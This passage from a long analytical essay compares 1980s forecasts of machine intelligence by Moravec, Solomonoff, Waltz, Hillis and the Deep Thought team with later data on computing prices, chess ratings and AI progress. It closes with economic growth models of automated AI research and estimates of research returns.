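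A harder problem for the forecast was that AI had improved slowly while computing became vastly cheaper. Moravec argues in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that this happened because AI researchers' spending per machine fell as fast as prices did. They used machines worth $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s and $10,000 by the late 1980s, so a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. If this is right, forecasters should have tracked the computing power that AI programs actually used over those thirty years, rather than price-performance.

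In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether progress in AI depended on the median researcher's computer or the best one. If it was the median, a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a computer that runs 100 million instructions a second, the price of computing halves every year, and AI needs a million times that power. They succeed in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on hardware could bring AI in year 17. With ten researchers it could arrive in year 14, provided that ten people can make all the discoveries, which Moravec doubted. Hanson pointed out that the model lacked the important part, a rule for how quickly a given number of researchers with a given amount of computing make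 discoveries.

In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, is representative of the rest of the brain. He instead counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got a figure a hundred times Moravec's. Because Moravec assumed that the price of computing halves every year, even a hundredfold difference would delay the predicted date by less than seven years.

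### Two estimates from the same computer

The Connection Machine, built by Thinking Machines, had up to 65,536 small processors working at once. In the winter of 1988, the journal *Daedalus* published articles by two people who had worked on it, David Waltz and Daniel Hillis, who disagreed greatly about how much hardware a mind needs.

In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) estimated when memory equal to the whole brain's would become affordable, using the mathematician Jacob Schwartz's estimate of the brain's capacity. He set an affordable price of $20 million, which would buy five Connection Machines. They had about one four-millionth of the brain's processing power and the same fraction of its memory. A brain's worth of memory cost about $20 trillion, but memory had become ten times cheaper every five years for thirty-five years. At that rate, it would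 cost $20 million after thirty years, in about 2017.

Waltz based his forecast for processing power on the American Strategic Computing Initiative's stated goal of a thousandfold increase in computing power within ten years. He extended that pace until it closed the gap with the brain, and expected a machine with the brain's processing power by 2012. The price trend for memory would have given 2021.

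A government target, though, is a commitment to spend money trying to raise some quantity to a set level by a deadline. Its growth rate is whatever would meet that deadline. Japan's Fifth Generation project was another such commitment. Waltz had some reason to trust the American target, since the Connection Machine had reached its speed without exotic materials or extreme miniaturisation, both of which engineers could still try. But he extended a ten-year goal over more than twenty years, and no agency had made a commitment for the second decade.

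Waltz thought that once the hardware arrived, researchers would still have to work out how a mind is organised, gather the knowledge and engineer the software to make it intelligent. He expected this to take until "well beyond 2017". A machine with the right structure might then need up to twenty years to learn what an adult knows, and the first attempt would probably fail. He also cited Frederick Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, for the view that adding more people doesn't speed up such work. In Solomonoff's equations, by contrast, adding researchers does speed up progress.

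Hillis, in the same issue, estimated how much a person learns. People memorise random syllables at no more than about one "chunk" a second, and he took a chunk to be less than 100 bits. Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and forgot nothing would know less than 50 billion bits at the age of twenty. Real learning is slower, and Hillis settled on a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. He guessed that thinking requires access to a large part of this store several times a second. After allowing for inefficient storage, he put the rate at about 100 billion bits a second, which the Connection Machine could already achieve.

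Waltz's figure for memory is about 300 million times Hillis's. If prices fall tenfold every five years, closing that gap would take more than forty years. Waltz counted everything the brain's connections could hold, whereas Hillis counted what a person acquires and could use. Hillis also allowed that thought might not require seeing or moving, while Moravec had based his whole estimate on seeing. Data on computer prices could not settle which of them was right.

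### Rating points per ply

In chess, forecasters could measure how much extra computing power improved play. A player's rating is based on results against other rated players, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. Programs search a tree of possible moves, in which one move by one side is called a ply. In 1978 James Gillogly and Monroe Newborn independently plotted the strength of programs against computing power. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that Newborn and David Levy later plotted the best machine ratings against the year.

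Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories ran a cleaner test in which his machine Belle, then the computer world champion, played copies of itself that differed only in search depth. In the first experiment, with depths from 3 to 8 plies, an extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In the second, which he ran with Joe Condon at depths from 4 to 9, it added 217, with slight evidence that the gains shrank after the sixth ply.

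Each match had only twenty games. If the deeper version scored 16 out of 20, its implied advantage would be about 240 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90 to 640. Heinz notes that the usual formula for this interval understates the uncertainty when there are so few games. He thought at least 1,000 games per match were needed to tell whether the gains shrink. He later played between 1,050 and 3,000 games per match with a newer program, at depths of up to 12 plies, and found that the gains do shrink.

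The most important forecast came from the builders of Deep Thought, a chess machine that graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University designed. In January 1988 Kasparov said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought beat one ten months later, and by 1990 it had a rating of 2552. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) explained in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* how they expected Deep Thought's successor to beat Kasparov.

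With good pruning, searching one ply deeper means examining about six times as many positions. The new machine would be a thousand times faster than Deep Thought, enough to search 3.9 plies deeper. At about 200 rating points a ply, this would add nearly 800 points. Deep Thought had been playing at about 2600 since its last increase in speed, so its successor should reach 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record. Deep Thought's developers believed speed alone would make the new machine a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov accepted that such a machine could beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the very best players to learn its weaknesses.

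Under this rule, a program's rating rises by a fixed amount each time computing power multiplies by six, so exponential growth in computing power produces a straight-line rise in rating. The ratings that Hsu and colleagues list roughly fit this pattern. The best programs passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought stood at 2552 in 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year. At that rate, ratings would reach Kasparov's record of about 2900 in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. Three points chosen knowing the outcome prove little, but the comparison suggests why the team's forecast was too early. It assumed that a thousandfold gain in speed would arrive on schedule, while the trend already reflected years of ordinary delays.

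The forecast based on chess ratings also had an indisputable target, a win against the champion, but it applied only to chess. Hsu and colleagues didn't expect the match to show whether machines can think.

### A hundred million sentences

Hanson's other objection to Moravec was that many AI researchers had avoided chess and vision because those fields depended on fast computers. These researchers worked on problems where they thought a lack of knowledge held programs back, so knowledge was the natural quantity for them to track.

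A medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it contained no general knowledge of people, diseases or bicycles. The largest attempt to build a database of such common-sense knowledge was Cyc. Lenat, who had written Eurisko, led the ten-year project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Moravec (1991) reports in *The Universal Robot* that the project estimated the finished database would contain over one hundred million logical sentences about everyday objects and actions.

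That gives a quantity, an arrival level and a period, which together imply a pace of ten million sentences a year. If a person could write and check one sentence a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, the whole database would take about 830 person-years, or 83 people working for a decade. At one sentence every ten minutes, finishing in a decade would take more than 800 people. With a fixed staff writing by hand, knowledge grows linearly. It can grow faster only if the program adds sentences itself, which is roughly what Solomonoff's Milestone D, a machine that learns from reading, was meant to achieve.

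At a hundred bits each, the target of a hundred million sentences would come to ten billion bits, which is within the range that Hillis allowed for what a person learns. But it was unclear whether any number of sentences would be enough. Waltz illustrated the difficulty with the rule that birds can fly, which needs exceptions for penguins and ostriches, then for dead birds, birds with clipped wings, and birds with their feet in cement. He saw no way to complete such a list. Moravec also worried that because each new fact can interact with all the others, a program with a large store of facts could overwhelm the computers of the day. If so, forecasters couldn't treat knowledge and computing power separately, and the date when the last sentence was entered would be a poor guide to when the program could use its knowledge.

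### Feedback without equations

Moravec described AI speeding up its own development. In his 1978 revision, he wrote that human-equivalent machines could work as programmers and engineers, improving the hardware and software "which make them what they are", so that each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last. He saw a weaker form of this loop already operating, since engineers designed all new integrated circuits with the help of computers, and he expected these design aids to improve as computers did.

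He did not explicitly include any of this in his calculations, though it may have influenced one date. He expected a human-equivalent machine to cost about as much as a pocket calculator fifteen years after the first one appeared. At the usual rate of a tenfold improvement every five years, a machine that first cost a million dollars would still cost $1,000 by then, while a simple calculator already sold for $5 in 1976. He mentioned cheap robot labour as a reason for prices to keep falling, but did not estimate its effect.

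Of these forecasts, only Solomonoff's has an equation for the effect of AI on research. Waltz and Hillis did not include this feedback in their estimates. The Deep Thought team had a very small feedback loop in its laboratory, where the program adjusted about 120 of its own settings to match the moves in 900 master games. This took days, while adjusting the settings one at a time would have taken years, but the results were no better than the settings other teams had tuned by hand. The projected rating of 3400 was based on the machine's gain in speed, not on this tuning.

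Moravec's numbers can be used in that equation, since its only inputs are a rate of price decline and a budget. If the cost of computing halves every eighteen months before any machine contributes to the research, A rises from 0.173 to 0.461. With Solomonoff's budget of R = 0.1, the infinity point then comes 5.6 years after the start instead of 11.

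## What the models of the 1980s could predict, and the first premise tested

Solomonoff's model contains separate predictions about how fast computing hardware gets cheaper, how long the feedback phase lasts, and when it begins. Only the hardware prediction was an ordinary extrapolation that anyone could check against later prices. The predicted length of the feedback phase, 5.6 or 11 years, was conditional on machines that can do computer science. The start of the phase depended on a theory of problem solving that Solomonoff expected within 1 to 50 years.

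### Forty years of cheaper computing

Under Solomonoff's rule that the cost of computing halves every four years, computing would become about a thousand times cheaper between 1985 and 2025. The cost actually fell much faster. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of standard computing tasks on machines from the adding machine to the desktop computer. After inflation, the cost fell at a continuous rate of 74% a year from 1985 to 1995, halving every eleven months, and 61% a year from 1995 to 2006, halving every fourteen months. Over those 21 years, computing became about 1.35 million times cheaper.

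Solomonoff's figure of four years fit the recent past fairly well. In Nordhaus's series, inflation-adjusted prices halved every 3.2 years in the decade before 1985, the slowest decade since the Second World War. Inflation was high, so actual dollar prices fell even more slowly, at close to Solomonoff's rate. He extrapolated the trend correctly, but it ended at about the time he published.

After 2006 the answer depends on the type of chip. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched chips' performance to their prices. They found that progress slowed in the mid-2010s, far more for ordinary processors than for graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and which AI researchers took up around 2010. Between 2015 and 2022 the cost of computing on a GPU halved every 3.7 years. At the average pace for ordinary processors, the cost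 would have taken 21 years to halve. (Their rates are in base-10 logarithms, so the 8% a year they give for GPUs means about 21% more computing per dollar each year.) For the most recent years, Epoch AI divided the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar rose 49% a year.

| Period | Hardware | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
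|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | Computers of all kinds | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Computers of all kinds | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Computers of all kinds | 14 months |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 1.7 years |

Joined end to end, these series show that computing became about 290 million times cheaper between 1985 and the end of 2025. The total is rough because the series measure different things. Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025, shows a 37-fold gain, about four times the gain in the joined series over those years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reviews older data and reports a much slower long-run gain of tenfold every 7.7 years for floating-point arithmetic, the kind used in scientific computing.

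This is what each rule implies for the machine that cost $10 million in 1985, Solomonoff's price for a brain's worth of hardware:

| Rule | Improvement, 1985 to 2025 | Cost in 2025 (1985 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's halving every four years | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Tenfold every 7.7 years | 160,000 | $64 |
| Moravec's tenfold every five years | 100 million | 10 cents |
| The measured series, joined | 290 million | 3 cents |

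Moravec's 1978 rule proved very accurate. Its agreement with the data for earlier decades is less impressive because, as AI Impacts points out, Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec. But most of the period in the table came after Moravec stated the rule.

Moravec later became too optimistic about the growth of computing. By the late 1990s its doubling time seemed to be shrinking. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) put it at two years up to the 1970s, eighteen months in the 1980s and one year by 1997. The caption to *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) describes an "accelerating rate of innovation". Solomonoff's equations also produce shrinking doubling times once machines join the research. But no machines had joined it, and after 2006 the doubling times lengthened again. Under Solomonoff's law, d(ln x)/dt = Ac, the price of computing halves every eleven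 months only if the research community is 4.3 times its starting size, or more than three machine researchers for every person. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the price of computing whether the feedback loop has begun.

### The price of a brain

Solomonoff's other hardware figure, the $10 million brain, was also badly wrong. The fastest computer of the mid-1980s, the Cray X-MP, cost about $15 million and did 800 million arithmetic operations a second, so $10 million bought roughly half a billion operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's abilities, which is about two million times what $10 million bought. Solomonoff expected parallel machines to be cheaper than a Cray, and working back from today's AI chips along the measured series gives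 a smaller error, a factor of about 100,000, but in his afterthoughts he had allowed for a factor of only 3 to 10.

Yet the forecast was nearly right. Solomonoff's figure for 2025 was $10,000. At the average price of AI chips sold in late 2025, 10¹⁵ operations a second (in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI) cost about $11,000. Prices fell some 280,000 times further than he expected, but the brain needed about 100,000 times more computing power than he assumed, so the errors nearly cancelled. Adjusting his figure for inflation would raise it to about $30,000, which is still close.

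The $11,000 covers only the chips, without servers or electricity, and the brain estimate is very uncertain. Carlsmith's estimates based on how neurons signal range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would cost about $110 to $1.1 million. A company could afford even the top of that range. The hardware part of Solomonoff's first premise has therefore held up, since brain-equivalent hardware did get cheap.

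The premise also says that such hardware works as a researcher once a general theory exists. Until recently there was no sign of this. In Solomonoff's example, a research community a hundred times the human one corresponds to price-performance about nine million times its 1985 level. Measured price-performance passed that level around 2011, when human researchers still used machines as tools.

Research output did not keep up with hardware either. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the stock of computing power doubled about every two years, while the yearly output of AI papers and patents doubled every ten. They explain the gap with a standard economic formula in which output depends on computing power K and the number of researchers L:

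output = (productivity) × K^0.2 × L^0.8

They took the exponent 0.2 from the share of research organisations' income that does not go to wages, instead of fitting it to the AI data. With the staff unchanged, computing power has to double five times for output to double once. Papers are a poor measure of progress, and machine performance on standard tests grew faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. But none of these measures grew as fast as hardware improved, so forecasts that converted hardware prices directly into AI progress would have been too early.

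### The milestones in 2026

Large language models now meet Milestone D, the ability to read almost any English text and absorb most of it. During training, such a model goes through an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters slightly at each word to get better at predicting the next one. Solomonoff was right that a machine would have to learn English, though it did not need the graded lessons he had in mind. Unlike a human reader, a trained model doesn't permanently retain what it reads unless somebody trains it further or gives it a separate memory.

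In a practical sense, AI has also reached Milestone C, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do part of the research on their successors.

Solomonoff's Milestone E was problem-solving ability near a human's in the fields for which the machine was designed, presumably mathematics, science and industry. The evidence that AI has reached it is very strong in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified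 it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof doesn't show a machine doing the whole job alone. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The results in physics cover more ordinary work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Solomonoff had predicted that artificial intelligence would eventually cost less than human intelligence, and for calculations of this kind it does. However, people had already chosen and defined the problems, which is a large part of a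 scientist's work.

On this evidence, Milestone E has arrived for well-defined problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. The intervals Solomonoff thought more likely put it between 1995 and 2023, and his full range extends into the 2040s. The milestones also came in the order he predicted, with machines learning to read first and reaching expert problem solving a few years later. His dates deserve less credit, because a range spanning several decades is hard to get wrong.

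Milestone F is a capacity equal to that of the whole computer science community, which Solomonoff expected from ten thousand copies of the Milestone E machine. In hardware alone, the world is far past it. If one brain is taken as 10¹⁵ operations a second, the AI chips sold in 2025 equal about 15 million brains, 1,500 times his ten thousand. If each of those had done the work of a computer scientist, the field would have been transformed within weeks. That didn't happen because most of the chips serve customers or train new models, and a brain's worth of computing power doesn't automatically do a researcher's job.

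### Did the general theory arrive?

Today's systems do most of what Solomonoff wanted from Milestone B, to some degree, but nobody derived them from a theory of how to solve problems. A language model forms its concepts during training, and its builders cannot fully identify these concepts or explain how the model uses them.

One could argue that a general theory arrived anyway. A single training method works for English, programming and mathematics, which is the kind of generality Solomonoff wanted. His algorithmic probability was a theory of prediction, and language models acquire much of their ability by learning to predict. They are closer to his programme than to the expert systems he complained about.

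Large-scale learning works in many fields, but its success doesn't explain why it works. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are curves, fitted to experimental results, that relate a model's accuracy to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Douglas and Verstyuk call this a "black-box" relationship. It gives a good estimate of how much better a model will predict text after ten times as much training, but not of which problems the model will then be able to solve. Large-scale learning seems to have bypassed Solomonoff's bottleneck rather than removed it.

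This matters for the forecast because he treated the theory and the hardware as independent. If the successful method requires enormous computing power, nobody could have made it work in 1990, however clever they were. Moravec had argued something close to this in their exchange, published as Hanson and Moravec (1998). He said that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He thought it a "giant mistake" to expect full intelligence from imitating conscious thought alone.

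Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of the growth in training compute, however. Douglas and Verstyuk cite a finding that the computing used to train leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022, which is 24 doublings, or a factor of about 17 million. GPU price-performance improved roughly twentyfold over the same years. Nearly all the rest came from developers buying more chips, using them better and running them for longer. Anyone tracking only price-performance, as nearly every forecaster of the 1980s did, would have missed most of the growth.

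### A hundred billion dollars a year

Solomonoff assumed a budget of ten million dollars a year for machine researchers. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025. To keep the numbers round, take a budget of $100 billion a year and his original price of $100 million for a community of ten thousand machines. Then R, the number of human-sized research communities that a year's money buys at starting prices, is 1,000 instead of 0.1. For large budgets, the time to the infinity point is approximately

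T = π/√(2AR)

With A = 0.1733 this gives 0.17 years, or about two months.

| Days from t = 0 | Size of the research community (c) | Price-performance (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.001 |
| 29 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 57 | 1,000 | 88 |
| 61 | infinite | infinite |

The total spent by then is only $17 billion. If t = 0 had been the start of 2025, the year in Solomonoff's example, the price of computing would have reached zero in early March.

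The easiest reply is that t = 0 has not happened, because the chips that companies buy are not yet machine researchers. This is surely part of the answer, but it is enough only if almost none of the money has bought working researchers. If 1% had, R would be 10 and the infinity point would still come after 19 months. The share would have to be 0.01% for it to come after Solomonoff's eleven years. So if machines are already doing a noticeable part of AI research, the equations are wrong about what happens next.

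They are wrong about hardware in at least two ways. In the model, a dollar buys the same amount of computing no matter how much buyers spend. In reality, heavy demand lets sellers charge more. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns a relatively high margin, and that Google's TPU v6e, valued at roughly what Google pays for it, gives more than twice as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip. Coyle and Hampton found that computing became more expensive after 2015 on one of their four benchmarks, and suggest demand from AI as one reason.

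Price-performance also improves in steps, when a new generation of chips goes on sale. In Epoch AI's data, it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The growth in the table above requires the price of a given level of performance to halve every two weeks by day 29. A manufacturer can't design, test and produce a new generation of chips in that time, however much it spends, and the equations don't include this delay.

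None of this refutes Solomonoff's original scenario, which has a budget of ten million dollars a year. In that scenario, the research community grows by only 24% in the two years after t = 0, which would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary increase in hiring.

### How the other forecasts turned out

Moravec's hardware dates can be compared with the cheapest machines people built. The comparison is approximate because the later machines use graphics cards and AI Impacts distrusts one widely copied list of such machines. Moravec also counted instructions, while later lists use floating-point operations. His 1998 figure for the brain, 100 trillion instructions a second, is about 30 trillion floating-point operations a second under the conversion in Grace (2015).

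| Year of forecast | Operations a second, and price | Forecast date | Roughly when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1 trillion for $1 million | 1988 | 2000 |
| 1978 | 1 trillion for $10 million | 1998 | 1998 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion for $1,000 | 2030 | Mid-2010s |
| 1998 | 100 trillion for tens of millions of dollars | 2008 | Early 2000s |
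| 1998 | 100 trillion for $1,000 | 2020s | 2020 to 2026 |

Apart from the 1988 date, the hardware arrived on time or early, but without human-level intelligence. In 1998, $10 million could buy the computing power Moravec had once called human equivalence, yet no machine came close to a person's general ability. By then he had raised the requirement a hundredfold. The "truly smart machines" he had predicted for 2010, by analogy with evolution, did not appear that year either.

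Waltz, who was more cautious, expected affordable brain-scale hardware by 2017 and intelligent machines "well beyond" that year, which looks about right. Hillis had argued that a mind might need only a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred, read at 100 billion bits a second. A language model with three billion parameters of four bits each is small enough to run on a phone. It holds 12 billion bits and reads about 120 billion bits a second to produce ten words or word fragments a second. It can converse in English, so Hillis's estimate no longer looks absurdly low, but the models that do research-level mathematics are far larger.

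Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, five years after the earliest date its designers had suggested. Their rule that each sixfold increase in the number of moves explored adds 200 rating points was much more accurate. According to Moravec, chess machines improved from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of moves they could explore rose ten-million-fold. That is nine sixfold increases, so the rule predicts a gain of 1,800 points. The actual gain was about 1,900. Better ideas account for some of that gain, so the agreement is partly luck, but the rule describes four decades of progress quite well.

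Cyc aimed for a hundred million hand-checked sentences in ten years. After more than thirty years it had about 25 million, so it had grown at less than a tenth of the planned pace. Language models picked up much of the same common-sense knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone writing it out as logic.

The government programmes came closer to their hardware goals than to their goals for intelligence. Japan ended the main Fifth Generation project in 1992 with some impressive parallel machines for logical reasoning, but without the intelligent computers it had promised. The American Strategic Computing Initiative had wound down by 1993, and its autonomous land vehicle never became useful to the army. Its target of a thousandfold increase in computing power within ten years, which Waltz had trusted, was a fairly good forecast. The cost of computing fell about 1,700-fold between 1985 and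 1995, and the fastest computer of 1997 was more than a thousand times as fast as that of 1984.

### What a correct date is worth

Solomonoff's price for a brain in 2025 was correct, but his figures for the price trend and the brain were each wrong by a factor of at least 100,000. The correct price is therefore not evidence that he understood either. The chess forecast was off by five years, but its rule held up when researchers tested it step by step, so the forecast is more useful to anyone who wants to reuse the model.

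Moravec's prediction for the 2020s is harder to judge. In his 1998 essay he predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in that decade, and AI has since reached expert level in several fields, as of the 2020s. His view that progress in AI follows the computing power available to researchers also looks much better than it did in 1990. But he chose the 2020s because he assumed that human-level AI would not arrive until machines cost less than a worker.

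Developers did not wait. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take a single brain-equivalent machine more than three hundred years. Companies pay for training on this scale because they can then run as many copies of the finished model as their hardware allows. Solomonoff had pointed out in 1985 how cheap such copies would be. Moravec predicted the right decade but did not consider copying, the main commercial reason for building such machines.

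## The second premise: more researchers, human or machine, bring faster progress

Solomonoff assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles the proportional rate at which computing gets cheaper, no matter how cheap it already is. Economists made the same assumption about ideas for a while. In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, new ideas arrive in proportion to the number of researchers times the stock of existing ideas, which is mathematically the same as Solomonoff's law. Five years later Charles Jones pointed out that the data contradicted this assumption. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold since 1950, but productivity was growing no faster than before.

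### Jones's law

Jones proposed a more flexible growth law:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant that scales the rate of progress. A is again the growing quantity, not Solomonoff's constant. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β), which makes the two exponents easier to interpret.

As before, λ measures how strongly the speed of progress responds to the number of researchers. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, perhaps because many researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number makes progress only 41% faster. A value above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. Solomonoff supposed something like this in his afterthoughts about machines that share everything in full detail.

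The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate when β = 1 and cuts it by 13% when β = 0.2. With λ = 1 and β = 0, Jones's law becomes Solomonoff's law for hardware.

Now suppose that machines do all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a given chip does. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers, so L = CA, where C depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into Jones's law gives

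dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This has the form dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β, so A becomes infinite at a finite date whenever λ is larger than β. Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining problems are harder, which divides it by 2^β. Forecasters usually state the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio.

For example, when β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 23% longer than the one before if r = 0.7, and 24% less time if r = 1.4.

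| Doubling | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 7.4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Third | 9.1 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Fifth | 13.8 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Tenth | 39 | 6 | 0.5 |
| All ten together | 182 | 60 | 23 |

In the model, improvement becomes infinite after 25 months if r = 1.4, but if r = 0.7 it always stays finite and takes fifteen years to reach a thousandfold.

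But r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of very fast progress. Suppose r = 0.7 and research labour jumps tenfold when machines take over the research, because the company's chips can run far more machine researchers than it had people. The growth rate rises fivefold at once (10^0.7), from one doubling every six months to one every five weeks. It then declines, returning to its old level after 23 months. By then software is about 215 times as efficient as it was before the jump, compared with 14 times at the old pace. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), expect an even larger jump, to a machine workforce orders of magnitude bigger than today's group of leading human researchers. If they are right about that, progress would be very fast for the first couple of years after full automation, whether r is above or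 below 1.

### Eighteen times as many people for Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many researchers it took to maintain this pace by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. The number had risen more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s. Under Solomonoff's law, eighteen times as many researchers should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed at roughly two years.

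These figures also give an estimate of r. If A grows at a steady rate, the two effects in Jones's law must cancel, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The returns ratio, λ/β, is therefore the growth rate of A divided by that of L. Transistor counts grew about 35% a year and research effort a little under 7%, so r is about 5. Steady growth rates determine only the ratio of the two exponents, so Bloom's group set λ to 1 and got a β of about 0.2. For the whole American economy they got a β of about 3, so chips are an unusually favourable case.

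Solomonoff was wrong to leave β out, then, but for hardware the error was small. If β is 0.2 instead of zero in his equations, and the budget is R = 0.1, the infinity point comes 14.6 years after the start instead of 11.0. It disappears altogether only if β reaches 1. (This calculation applies the figure for transistor counts to price-performance, which isn't quite the same quantity.)

### The returns to AI software research

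For software there is no equivalent of a transistor count. Researchers usually measure A by how much computing power a program needs to reach some fixed level of performance. Forethought collects estimates of how long this kind of efficiency takes to double:

| Field | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Training image recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
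| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) |
| Cost of running language models of equal performance, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to language models, for which they settled on six months. They thought eight months was too slow because it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training, and 3.6 months too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, judged that it had probably grown more slowly than software efficiency, and concluded that r is likely above 1. They may have understated progress, because these figures all exclude things that earlier systems could not do at any price.

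Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI were much less confident in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025). They first measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields, but the estimates were very uncertain and their range included values below 1.

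Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure for language models, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending. If staff get the other third, total research effort grew 3.2-fold a year. They estimated that software efficiency grew 3.0-fold a year, so r, the logarithm of efficiency growth divided by the logarithm of effort growth, is about 0.96.

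That is close enough to 1 that the choice of software data determines whether, under Jones's law, progress accelerates without limit or slows down. With the same figures for OpenAI's inputs, r is 0.90 if software efficiency doubles every eight months and 1.20 if it doubles every six months, which is Forethought's figure. The ends of the range for training language models, 14 months and 5 months, give 0.52 and 1.44. A doubling time of about 7.2 months makes r equal to 1.

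All these estimates cover a period when computing power for experiments was growing quickly. To adjust for a fixed stock of chips, Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate by three in their baseline case, which leaves all of them below 1.

The data's main problems would remain even with better arithmetic. Ideas spill over between fields, so a count of papers on language misses work such as residual connections, a technique from computer vision that language models also use. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips likewise leaves out the academic research that the company draws on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. Researchers have only an average growth rate for software quality, not a detailed history, so they have to assume that progress was steady. That assumption is wrong if reasoning models, which work through a problem at length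 before answering, sped up progress.

The law itself may also fail. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It has no limit on how many can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested a version in which the present quality of software limits how much a sudden increase in research effort can achieve. This version is more believable but harder to fit to data.

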